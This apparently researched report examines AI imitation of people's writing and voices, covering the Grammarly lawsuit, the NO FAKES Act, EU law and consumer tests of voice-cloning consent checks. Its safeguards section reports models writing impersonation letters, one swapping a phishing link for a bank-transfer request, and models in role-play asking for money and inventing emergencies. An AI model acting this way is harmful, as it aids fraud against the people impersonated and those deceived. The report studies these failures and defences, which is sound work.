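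### Grammarly's Expert Review

Superhuman opened the Expert Review tool to paying customers in August 2025. Angwin describes how it worked in her complaint to a federal court in New York, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026). A customer who submitted a draft saw a message that Grammarly was finding experts to review it, then another that it was "applying ideas from" a named person. Comments under that person's name appeared beside passages of the draft. The customer could click to see a longer suggestion, which Grammarly presented as inspired by the expert, and a button that inserted sample text. The experts included the novelist Stephen King and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. According to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities*, they also included fairly obscure academics, and some of the people named were dead.

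The comments that Angwin quotes, such as "Sharpen the opening" and "Frame legal stakes succinctly", don't sound like anyone in particular. She alleges that Grammarly analysed her published work to infer what advice she would give, but a model given only her name and profession could have produced them. Unlike Dennett, she couldn't veto the model. She may disagree with its advice, and a user who gets a bad grade after following it may blame her.

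Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, announced that the company would disable the tool and "reimagine" it to give the experts more control, according to ClaimDepot's *Grammarly class action claims AI feature used journalists names without consent*. The company also defended the tool, saying the experts appeared "because their published works are publicly available", according to The Human2AI's *Grammarly faces class action over AI expert review feature* (2026), which cites a TechCrunch report. That does little to answer Angwin, who objects to Grammarly using her name to sell subscriptions at $12 a month, not to its reading her articles.

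Angwin wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name the tool used without consent, which she estimates is at least hundreds of people. A judge must approve this before the case can proceed as a class action. Withdrawing the tool doesn't end the suit, because she also seeks damages and the profits from the months it was running. Press coverage after her filing mentions no ruling, and her account of the tool is an allegation until a court rules on it.

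### Why she sued over her name

Three of Angwin's four claims rest on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. In the fourth, she asks that Superhuman give up profits she says it made unjustly at the experts' expense. None of the claims is for copyright infringement, and FindLaw describes the suit as a right-of-publicity case for the age of AI.

California's publicity statute forbids knowingly using another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in products or advertising without consent. New York's law forbids using a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Both protect obscure people as well as famous ones, and neither requires proof that customers were deceived. Superhuman therefore can't win just by showing that users understood "inspired by" to mean King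 had never read their essays.

Neither list includes a manner of writing. If Grammarly had attributed the same comments to an unnamed "investigative journalist", Angwin would have had no claim under either statute, even if the comments came from a model trained on every article she had published.

Copyright protects the words an author wrote but not the author's way of writing. The US Copyright Act excludes ideas, methods and concepts from protection, and courts generally treat a style as closer to these than to a text. Anyone may write about bullfighting in short, plain sentences like Hemingway's, as long as they don't copy his. Writers learn by imitating each other, and an author who owned a style could suppress other people's books. In a July 2024 report on digital replicas, the US Copyright Office recommended a federal right against unauthorised replicas of people's voices and appearance,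 but advised against including artistic style for the time being.

Courts don't always separate style from protected expression. In 1987 a federal court in New York ruled that the poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover of Manhattan, and the judge called style one ingredient of expression. But the poster also copied details of Steinberg's buildings. A shared style can help show that someone copied a particular work, but it isn't infringement on its own.

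Copyright is more useful against an imitator who reuses sentences, as Gemini 3 Pro did in Gupta and Ishihara's experiment. Ruth owns the copyright in the emails she wrote, even though her brother has the copies. If someone pasted a long, distinctive passage of hers into a forgery, she might have a case. A stock phrase like "happy with this purchase" is too short and ordinary to protect. Authors and AI companies have been fighting in court over a separate question, whether a developer may copy someone's writing to train a model. Even if the authors won, the developer would be liable for copying their writing, not for imitating their style.

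Publicity law may be easier to extend to writing style, because California's judges have developed a version that protects a person's "identity" and not only the items listed in the state's statute. In the 1980s, an advertising agency working for Ford hired one of Bette Midler's former backing singers to imitate her in a commercial. A federal appeals court held in 1988 that the statute didn't help Midler, since the voice on the recording was the other singer's. But it held that deliberately imitating a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product was unlawful under the judge-made rule. A columnist whose readers would recognise her prose without a byline could try the same argument against a company that sold imitations of it. The argument is much less promising for a private person, whose style is familiar only to friends and colleagues.

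### The right that the NO FAKES Act would create

Publicity law varies by state, and many performers want a national rule. The NO FAKES Act would create one. The bill's main Senate sponsors are Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. Coons introduced the current version, S. 4591, on 20 May 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously by voice vote on 18 June, as Donaldson (2026) reported for the law firm Holland & Knight.

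On 30 September, Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relies on Politico's reporting, notes that Cruz had voted for the bill in committee. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

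The committee's text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give every individual a property right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. In the bill, a "digital replica" is a computer-generated recording, image or video that is highly realistic and readily identifiable as the person. The term does not cover the system that makes the replica.

People could license this right but not sell it outright while they lived. A living adult's licence could last at most ten years and would have to be in writing, with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A child's licence would need a court's approval and could last at most five years or until the child turned eighteen, whichever came first. These limits wouldn't apply where a union agreement covered digital replicas.

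Heirs would hold the right for ten years after a death. They could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years in all, by showing recent authorised public use of the dead person's voice or likeness. An old record or film that is still on sale would count as public use, so a singer's estate could renew easily, but most ordinary families couldn't. The bill would give heirs as much power to license a replica as to refuse one, so Christopher Pelkey's heirs could authorise a new video of him without any evidence that he would have wanted it.

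Under the bill, anyone who knowingly made an unauthorised digital replica available to the public would be liable to the person shown, or to whoever held the right. Anyone who distributed a tool designed or marketed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of specific people would also be liable, but the distributor of a general image generator usually wouldn't be. Labelling a replica as AI-generated would be no defence, so liability wouldn't depend on whether anyone was deceived. The bill therefore protects the person's right to consent to being replicated.

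### Duties and penalties for platforms

Under the bill, a site that mainly hosts users' uploads would have to register an agent with the Copyright Office to receive complaints. To avoid liability, it would have to take a replica down as soon as feasible after a valid complaint, tell the uploader, and remove later uploads of the same file. Software can recognise those uploads by a digital fingerprint, a code calculated from the file's contents. The bill imposes no wider duty to monitor. A new video of the same person would have a different fingerprint, so that person would have to find it and complain again.

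A successful plaintiff could claim actual losses plus the defendant's profits from the replica, or a fixed sum if that was larger:

| Defendant | Fixed sum |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A platform that made a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that made no such effort | $5,000 per display or copy, up to $750,000 per work |
| Any other organisation | $25,000 per work |

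If each viewing counts as a display, a platform that ignored its duties would reach the $750,000 limit after 150 viewings. A court could add punitive damages for malice or fraud.

The bill has exceptions for news, for documentary and biographical work that isn't presented as authentic, for commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, and for fleeting or negligible uses. None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas. Meta's defence that a chatbot was a parody would therefore fail for explicit video, however it was labelled.

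### The dispute over free speech

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, urged Congress to reject the bill. In June, Trendacosta (2026) made the group's case in *Tell Congress*. Her claim that the bill would create a property right in a person's "look, voice, and general style" is wrong, or at least very loosely put, because the committee's text never mentions style.

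Her group's objection to the takedown procedure is stronger. In a letter to the committee, EFF and other organisations warned of a "heckler's veto", in which someone who dislikes a lawful satire gets it removed by complaining. A platform loses very little by removing a video, but may be sued if it leaves the video up. Platforms already face this incentive under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law that governs copyright complaints online.

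The sponsors have tried to meet this objection. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists a procedure that lets uploaders contest a removal and an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions. The bill would also make anyone who knowingly sent a false complaint pay at least $25,000. A false complaint would count as knowing if the sender had not considered in good faith whether the material was parody.

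Contesting a removal looks slow and unpleasant. The uploader would need a signature witnessed by a notary, would have to give their contact details to the person who complained, and would have to accept that a federal court could hear the case. The platform could then restore the video after at least 14 days, but would not have to. If a satirist posted a video two weeks before an election and it was wrongly removed, it could stay offline until after the vote.

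EFF also says a platform that guesses wrong about satire faces penalties of up to $750,000 per work, but under the bill that limit is for platforms that made no good-faith effort to comply. Others would face $25,000. EFF is right that the bill doesn't protect an honest mistake about satire. A platform that reasonably believed something wasn't a digital replica would owe only actual damages, but that limit wouldn't apply to a platform that reasonably mistook a digital replica for parody.

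The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the bill would ban sharing any computer-generated likeness without authorisation, or building a tool that can make one, and then carve out exceptions. This overstates the bill's reach, since the bill covers only highly realistic likenesses, not cartoonish ones, and doesn't cover a tool merely because it can make replicas.

Cruz's worry was closer to EFF's. On the Senate floor he asked whether the AI images that Donald Trump shares, or satire from sites like *The Onion*, might break the law. He had already questioned the protection for parody in committee, where two other Republicans also raised free speech concerns, according to Complete Music Update (2026). Blackburn replied that the bill wouldn't threaten free speech and would help against online scams. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is" and pointed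 to its hearings and broad support. *The Onion* would probably win if sued under this bill, but the number of hearings doesn't resolve the harder problem of what platforms would remove before a judge had looked at it.

EFF also thinks the bill's limits on licences are too weak to protect an actor who signs with a film studio. This worry has some basis, because the bill would let replicas made under a licence stay in use, on the licence's original terms, after it expired. That falls well short of the consent Danaher and Nyholm wanted, which the source person could withdraw.

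### Laws that cover faces and voices but not prose

A court would probably reject an argument that the NO FAKES Act covers writing. Someone might make that argument by pointing out that literary critics speak of an author's "voice", and that the bill's definition includes a replica embodied in a "transmission", which an email arguably is.

The definition covers works in which the person didn't actually "perform or appear", words that fit sound and pictures but not prose. The bill would override some newer state laws on voice and likeness but would leave states free to legislate about writing.

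The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. It defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make one must disclose that it is artificial. The duty for text is much narrower. It covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. National authorities enforce them, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

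Another duty in the Act could matter more for written imitation. If an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. If Ruth's phone answered her brother by itself, its developer might have to make sure he was told. If Ruth approved each draft and pressed send, the duty probably wouldn't apply, because he would be dealing with her.

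Denmark's government went further than the AI Act in a draft amendment to its copyright law, which it put out for consultation in July 2025. The draft would let people object when somebody publishes a realistic digital imitation of them without consent, and the protection would last for 50 years after death. It allows satire and parody. But it protects physical characteristics such as appearance and voice, so it wouldn't help someone whose prose was copied. China's court guidelines also leave it unclear whether a person's writing style is protected.

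### Laws against deceit

Some older rules cover impostors who deceive people, regardless of the medium. In California, for example, it has been a crime since 2011 to impersonate a real person online or by other electronic means, knowingly and without consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. The impersonation must be credible, meaning that another person did believe it or reasonably would. The maximum penalty is a year in jail and a $1,000 fine, and a victim who suffers loss can also sue.

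The law applies to impersonation with AI even though it doesn't mention AI. A good imitation of someone's style could help the prosecution, because it makes the impersonation more credible. Ordinary parody doesn't break the law, because nobody would reasonably believe it. The replies from Ruth's phone don't break it either, because she agreed to them and means no harm.

A US Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in April 2024 forbids falsely posing as a business or government body, or as one of their officials or employees, in a way likely to affect someone's conduct regarding goods or services. A fraudster who emails a fake invoice as a supplier's accountant breaks the rule, whether or not the email sounds like the accountant. In February 2024 the agency proposed covering the impersonation of private individuals too, but the version that took effect didn't include them. Only the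 agency can enforce the rule, so victims can complain but can't sue under it.

### A forged resignation

Iofinova and colleagues imagined an attacker who sends a rude resignation to the victim's employer. Suppose Ruth's former partner has kept 75 of her emails and trains a small model on them. He opens an email account in her name and uses the model to write her manager a resignation in her style, in lower case and with a "ta" at the end. Her manager believes it and offers her job to someone else. Suppose Ruth lives in each of these places in turn.

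| Law | Does it cover the email? | Who could act? |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright | Only if it copies enough of her own wording | Ruth |
| California and New York publicity statutes | No, because the email doesn't advertise or sell anything | Nobody |
| NO FAKES Act, if passed | No, because it is text | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | No, because it is private text from a private person | Nobody |
| Danish draft of 2025 | No, because it doesn't imitate her face or voice | Nobody |
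| California's impersonation offence | Yes | A prosecutor, and Ruth if she suffers loss |
| Federal Trade Commission rule | Probably not, because it has little to do with goods or services | Only the agency, if it disagreed |

California's judge-made publicity right is a possible exception to the second row. Its elements, as Angwin sets them out, include using someone's name "to the defendant's advantage", and Ruth's lawyer could argue that revenge is an advantage. This would be a less direct way to hold the man responsible than the impersonation offence, which he had plainly committed.

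Other laws might help. If the email had contained a false confession to stealing from the office, Ruth could consider suing for defamation. The federal stalking charge used against Florence would be hard to bring over a single email.

Ruth would still have to prove who sent it. She would probably need the email provider's account records, which police or a court can demand.

If he instead left the resignation as a voicemail in a clone of Ruth's voice, the message would be a digital replica under the NO FAKES Act. Ruth probably still couldn't sue under the bill, because it covers replicas made available to the public and he left the message for one manager. The same limit would exclude most of the fraudulent calls in which criminals posed as executives. The bill could apply to some sellers of voice-cloning tools, and it would cover a fake celebrity in a public advertisement for a scam. But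 private calls would mostly fall under the older laws against fraud and impersonation, much as emails do.

### Whether style should have an owner

Laws against deceit don't cover an imitator who is open about the imitation. Ruth's former partner could publish a chatbot that writes exactly like her, label it as an imitation, and let strangers ask it about his relationship with her. Ruth would have a real grievance but no obvious remedy under most of these laws. The chatbot isn't a credible impersonation under California law if nobody would mistake it for Ruth, and the NO FAKES Act doesn't cover it if it only writes. The publicity statutes don't help her either, because he hasn't sold anything.

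A property right in writing style would protect Ruth, but it would be a poor fit because friends and relatives often write alike. If she owned her habits of writing in lower case, saying "ta" and proposing another day, a brother who shared them might infringe her right whenever he declined an invitation. Judges would have to decide such cases with statistical tests that still work poorly on short messages.

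A more sensible law would regulate what the imitator does with her messages. European Union data protection law already treats a private person's emails as personal data. It exempts purely personal activities, but the exemption generally doesn't cover publishing something to the whole internet, so Ruth could object to the chatbot there on the ground that the imitator had used her messages without a lawful reason. She wouldn't need to prove that her style was unique, and the law wouldn't stop her brother from saying "ta".

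## Safeguards and how well they have held

Ruth's former partner has 75 of her emails and wants to send her manager a forged resignation. The model might refuse to write it, or software might flag it on the way. If neither happens, her manager might phone her before replacing her. Researchers and consumer groups have tested several safeguards that companies control, but have published much less about checks that recipients can make.

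### When a model refuses

Iofinova and colleagues put four requests to each of five models from 2024: ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-Mini. Two requests were for letters that could make someone lose a job or a friend if an impostor sent them in that person's name. The other two were for letters that would direct the recipient's money or friends to an unfamiliar website. Gemini, Llama and Phi wrote all four letters. ChatGPT did too, though it needed a second message for one. Claude wrote neither of the first two letters but did write one of the website letters. It flagged the other website request as phishing, then wrote a version that replaced the suspicious link with a request for a bank transfer, which is hardly safer for the recipient.

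The researchers tried only these four requests and didn't reword any of them. Each was phrased as if the user wanted to send the letter as themselves, with no mention of impersonation. One of the letters Claude didn't write was an angry resignation. That counts as a success in the test, but a user who really hated their job and wanted to send the letter would consider it a fault.

A model can't distinguish an honest draft from a forged one if the difference lies outside the text. If Ruth and her former partner each pasted in her emails and asked for the same resignation letter, the model would receive identical input and have no basis for helping one and refusing the other. Suppose one such request in 10,000 is a forgery. A model that refused them all would turn away 9,999 honest users to stop one forger, and he could still write the letter himself.

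The company running the model may have more information. It could check whether the samples come from a mailbox the user has logged into, or whether one account is imitating thirty different people. These checks are more likely to catch a large fraud operation than a former partner who makes a single forgery.

Models do better when the user admits the purpose. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests how well models follow written rules for their behaviour, includes a request to write to a named employee while posing as a recruiter. Claude 3.7, Gemini 2 and GPT-4.1 all declined. The study marked down the Claude and Gemini refusals for being judgemental, so it was testing tone as well as whether the models refused. One example is weak evidence, and a fraudster can leave the purpose out.

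Role-play can also bypass a refusal. Shi and colleagues found that all the models they tested eventually asked for money while posing as the person they were imitating, and could invent an emergency as the reason. Many had refused when asked directly, but some of these later did it in character without an explicit instruction to ask for money. Perhaps they had been trained to recognise harmful requests, whereas here the harm came from plausibly continuing a character's conversation. The study doesn't report how many attempts this took, and newer models have replaced all those it tested.

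### What providers forbid

The big providers also set rules for their users. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban impersonation along with fraud and scams. A separate clause forbids using someone's likeness, "including their photorealistic image or voice", without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. That clause doesn't mention writing style. The forged resignation would break the general ban on impersonation, but a clearly labelled chatbot that wrote like Ruth might not break either rule.

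Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bans impersonating a living or dead person without explicit disclosure in order to deceive. People can complain to Google if another user has generated their likeness with its tools, but the complaint process handles only images and videos, so someone whose emails a Google model had imitated couldn't use it.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also applies to people who use other companies' products built on Claude. A clause in the April 2026 version, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), forbids using Claude's output to convince someone that they are communicating with a person when they aren't. The rule protects the recipient, so if Ruth's phone used Claude to answer her brother without telling him, her consent wouldn't excuse it. An earlier Anthropic policy also protected the person being impersonated, by barring users from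 impersonating real entities "without consent or legal right".

These rules let a company close an account once it discovers an impersonation, but they don't help it to discover one.

### Models that run on the imitator's own computer

Providers can't stop misuse by closing an account when someone runs a model such as Llama on their own laptop. The model's built-in refusals may not last either, because fine-tuning can damage safety training even when the user isn't trying to, as Iofinova and colleagues warn. Someone who trains a model on a former partner's emails to imitate her might remove the refusals in the process.

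Several of the remedies that Iofinova and colleagues propose are for downloadable models. Hugging Face, which distributes such models online, lets publishers require users to register or get approval before downloading one. Modified copies don't have to keep that requirement, so a user can often avoid it by downloading a near-identical version. The researchers want distributors to apply the original controls to modified copies too, and to use software that recognises similar models.

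They also suggest slightly altering the internal numbers of each downloaded copy of the model, so that investigators could trace an unauthorised copy to whoever first downloaded it. This might work if the copy turned up online. But a forged email doesn't contain the model that wrote it, so investigators would first need to find the imitator's computer, and by then they would probably have better evidence.

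Neither measure would affect models that people have already downloaded, and Iofinova and colleagues accept that nobody can restrict those now. They also ask developers to train models more thoroughly not to write harmful messages, though they admit that whether a request is harmful can depend on context.

Their least dramatic proposal, which may be more practical, is to develop better measures of how convincing an imitation is and how much text it takes. If emails were stolen from a school, such measures would help estimate how many victims had written enough for the thief to imitate them.

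### Consent checks at voice-cloning services

A voice-cloning service can ask the source person to speak before it clones their voice. In March 2025, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports tested whether six services did this effectively, using existing audio of one of its employees (*Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*).

| Service | Check before cloning | Weakness |
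|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | A ticked box or similar statement | Anyone can tick it |
| Resemble AI | A recording made in real time | Testers played existing audio from a computer |
| Descript | A consent statement read aloud | A clone from another service could read it |

NBC Miami describes Descript's statement as hard to fake without a clone from another service, while IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that the testers thought it easy to bypass. Both accounts can be right, because four of the other five services would make such a clone for anyone who ticked a box. Three of the four were free, and ElevenLabs charged $5.

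Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the sample was small, that some of the information came from the companies themselves, and that not all of them responded. These limits weaken any claim about the whole industry, but a single successful clone is enough to show that a tick box can fail to prevent cloning.

Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) describes a better check. For each attempt, the service generates a new sentence in which the speaker agrees to let a named model use their voice. The speaker reads it into a live microphone, and speech recognition confirms the words. Because the sentence is new, an old interview or voicemail won't contain it. The service must also check that the voice giving consent is the one it will clone, or a fraudster could read the sentence himself. Hugging Face's demonstration avoids that problem by making the clone from the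 consent recording itself.

The remaining weakness, the one in Descript's check, is that another speech program could generate the sentence in the source person's voice. A careful service therefore can't fully protect people, because someone can clone their voices without consent using a service with weaker checks or a free program on a laptop.

### What the voice services have changed

Some services still had weak safeguards in 2026. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared in July, describes tests of Speechify Studio, a product for making voiceovers. Studio showed users a consent script to read aloud but accepted a recording of something else. The testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and used the clone to repeat the message from the fake New Hampshire calls of 2024. Studio also read out the texts of several well-known scams.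 The federation is an advocacy group asking regulators to act, so it had reason to stress the failures, but anyone with an account could repeat most of the tests.

Speechify has since tightened the interface that software developers use to clone voices. Developers previously had to supply only the speaker's name and email address, but Speechify switched that method off on 23 September 2026, according to its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*. The speaker must now read a single-use phrase, and Speechify compares the recording with both the phrase and the voice to be cloned. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* says a developer can't pass on someone else's permission. The company gave developers less than its usual twelve months' notice because it considered unchecked cloning a safety liability.

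However, clones that developers made under the old rules still work. The new documentation doesn't mention Studio, the product that failed in July, so it is unclear whether Studio has the same check. The documentation also describes only how the check should work, and an outside test would be better evidence that it works as described.

According to ElevenLabs' *Safety* page, the company verifies users of its Professional Voice Cloning tool and blocks clones of celebrities and other high-risk voices. The page mentions no such verification for other clones. *Alania-2* (2026), which describes a Turkish speech system, is more explicit about this gap. The system's professional clones require a live reading and a voice match, but for instant clones the developers rely entirely on the user's statement that the speaker agreed. Instant clones need the least audio, so a fraudster who has only a short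 recording is most likely to use them.

A block on celebrity voices might have stopped the fake Biden calls, but it wouldn't help Ruth. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) has a form for reporting unauthorised use of a voice, but she could use it only after she found out that the clone existed.

Better evidence about these safeguards may have to come from the companies. In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED (Joint Economic Committee, *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation*, 2026). According to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026), she asked how many users they had flagged for breaking their rules, and what share they had caught before the user made a clone without consent. ElevenLabs told Axios that it used both automated and human reviews. The other three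 did not immediately respond. A list of safeguards wouldn't show that share, because a company can have many safeguards and still catch most offenders after they have made a clone.

### Why a typed phrase wouldn't prove consent

No one has an equivalent check for writing. When Ruth reads a sentence aloud, the recording contains both her agreement and a sample of her voice, which software can compare with the voice to be cloned. If she types the sentence, the text doesn't show that she typed it, because her former partner could copy the same words from a screen.

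A service could instead ask the user to write a new paragraph and compare it with the emails to be imitated. But authorship verification is unreliable on short texts, as Sawant's blog experiment showed, and honest users would fail the check if they wrote differently that day. An impostor could also get another model to write the paragraph.

The service could require the user to log into the mailbox that the samples came from. This would stop someone who had only a stolen file of emails, and it might also stop Ruth's former partner, since the 75 emails he has are in his own inbox. But a login proves access to an account, not consent, so Starbuck could have passed this check by logging in as Debbie.

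### Watermarks and detectors

If nothing prevents the forgery, software might detect that a machine wrote it. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key divides the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words before the model picks each word. The software makes the favoured words slightly more likely, and a detector with the key counts them. Human writers don't know the key, so if half the vocabulary is favoured, about half of their words will be favoured.

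The method is unreliable on short texts. If the watermark raises the share of favoured words to 70 per cent, a 200-word email would contain about 140. Assuming each word a human writes has an even and independent chance of being favoured, fewer than one human-written email in ten million would contain that many. A 20-word text message would contain about 14 favoured words, but nearly 6 per cent of human messages would contain at least that many by chance. A detector strict enough to avoid those false alarms would miss most of the short messages a model wrote.

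A watermark also works only if the model's operator applies it. Someone running a model privately can leave it out, and someone using a watermarked service can have a second model paraphrase the output. Researchers have proposed catching paraphrases by keeping a record of everything a service generates and searching it for text with the same meaning. Iofinova and colleagues point out that this won't work against privately fine-tuned models, because their output never enters such a record.

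Detectors that look for the typical habits of AI writing have less to find as the imitation improves, because fine-tuning replaces the model's habits with Ruth's. Iofinova's small trial with a commercial detector fits this argument.

Even a correct result from an AI-text detector may not help the recipient much. If Ruth often uses AI to tidy up her emails, a warning that AI wrote a resignation email in her name doesn't show whether she sent it. The warning would be more useful to an employer who knew that she never used AI.

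Marks on audio have similar limits. ElevenLabs publishes a classifier that recognises its own speech, but a clip that tests negative may still have come from another company's software. The Alania-2 developers label their output as AI-generated but don't yet watermark the sound, so the written label is lost when a fraudster plays the file over the phone.

### What a signed message proves

A digital signature proves that somebody with access to Ruth's secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since, no matter how good the imitation is. It doesn't prove that Ruth wrote the words or was holding the device.

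The recipient also has to know which key belongs to Ruth. Encryption alone doesn't show this, since the Rubio impersonator also used an encrypted app. Many email providers sign outgoing mail automatically, but the signature usually shows only which provider or organisation handled the message. If Ruth's former partner opened a free account in her name and sent the resignation letter from it, the letter could pass that check.

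A missing signature is a warning only if Ruth normally signs her messages and her manager's software looks for one. Few people do this.

If Ruth's former partner still had her unlocked laptop, he could sign the resignation with her real key, the weakness Iofinova and colleagues pointed out. A device that asks for a fingerprint or PIN before each signature would make this harder, unless he knew the PIN. If he did sign it, she could be worse off than if she had never signed her messages, because she would have to explain why a message with her valid signature wasn't hers.

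### Calling back

Recipients can look for mistakes in an imitation, but those mistakes may disappear. Questions about current events exposed the Princeton replicas, for example, but a model with web search could answer many such questions. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) argues that organisations should no longer trust a familiar voice or face without further verification. The same reasoning applies to a familiar writing style.

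The protection from calling a person back on a number the recipient already has doesn't depend on how good the imitation is. Suppose that Ruth's manager phones the number in her personnel file. Ruth answers and confirms 95 per cent of the messages that are really hers, and an impostor intercepts 1 per cent of the calls about forged ones. A confirmation would then multiply the odds that the message was genuine by 95. In the Princeton experiment, a friend's verdict of "real" multiplied them by only about 1.6. The phone figures are invented, but the impostor would have to intercept more than half of the calls before a confirmation became as weak a piece of evidence as the friend's verdict.

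The published evidence for calling back is mostly anecdotal. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) describes a father who was about to pay a fraudster when his real son happened to phone. Some of the scam texts in the Consumer Federation of America's tests discourage the recipient from calling back or telling relatives, which suggests that fraudsters consider such calls a threat. Neither source shows how many frauds calling back would prevent.

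The number used to call back has to come from the recipient's own records, or it may lead to an accomplice, like the false lawyers alleged in the Manhattan indictment. Calling back also fails if the impostor has the phone of the person being impersonated. Debbie Starbuck's family might have exposed her husband by insisting on a call, because he couldn't speak in her voice. Today, a man in his position could answer his wife's phone with a clone of her voice. The family would then need to see her in person, or ask someone who had.

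### Agreed code words

Families can agree on a word that a caller must give before anyone sends money. If they choose it face to face and never write it down, it won't be in any sample used to clone a relative's voice or writing style, so even a perfect imitation won't reveal it. If someone texts it to a relative who has forgotten it, a program that searches stolen messages may find it.

The person receiving the call has to ask for the family's code word rather than supply it, because an impostor could learn it by pretending to verify their identity first. A code word also doesn't protect against a husband or former partner who was there when the family chose it.

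Researchers don't seem to have tested how well family code words protect against cloned voices. People might not remember the word months later, and a frightened grandparent might still help a caller who sounds like their crying grandchild and claims to have forgotten it. Making that exception would defeat the code word whenever the imitation was convincing. Hanging up and calling the relative's usual number is probably easier to remember, but a code word is useful if the caller claims to have lost their phone.

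### Rules that no message can override

Companies can rely less on the recipient's judgement. They might require a second employee to approve any payment to a new bank account, and someone to phone the supplier on a number already on file, before the money is sent. It then doesn't matter whether an email sounds like the chief executive, because even she can't authorise the payment by email.

Suppose one employee in ten would approve a convincing false request. If two employees had to approve it and decided independently, one request in a hundred would get through. In practice the rate would be higher, because a story that convinced the first employee may also convince the second, who may assume the first has checked it. The second employee therefore needs to check something separately, such as the bank details.

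No controlled trial has tested these rules either, but the Braunschweig phishing study shows why relying on employees to be alert is risky. About a tenth of the employees who got model-tailored emails clicked, although all the participants had already had security training, according to BIFOLD. The researchers recommend training people with personalised examples, making it harder to link public information about them, and limiting the damage attackers can do, on the assumption that they will eventually compromise some accounts. Making public information harder to link may achieve little, since the models needed only a short profile.

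A similar rule would have protected people who were asked for login codes by someone posing as an official. Under it, nobody would share such a code, even with a real minister, so the recipient wouldn't have to work out who was asking.

The main drawback of a rule is that it also delays responses to genuine emergencies, and senior people have to accept it. If a chief executive sometimes demands and gets an exception, employees learn that exceptions are possible, and an impostor can ask for one too.

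Ruth's employer could also require a manager to speak to an employee in person before a resignation takes effect. Her former partner could then copy every habit in her emails, and even her voice, without making her lose her job.
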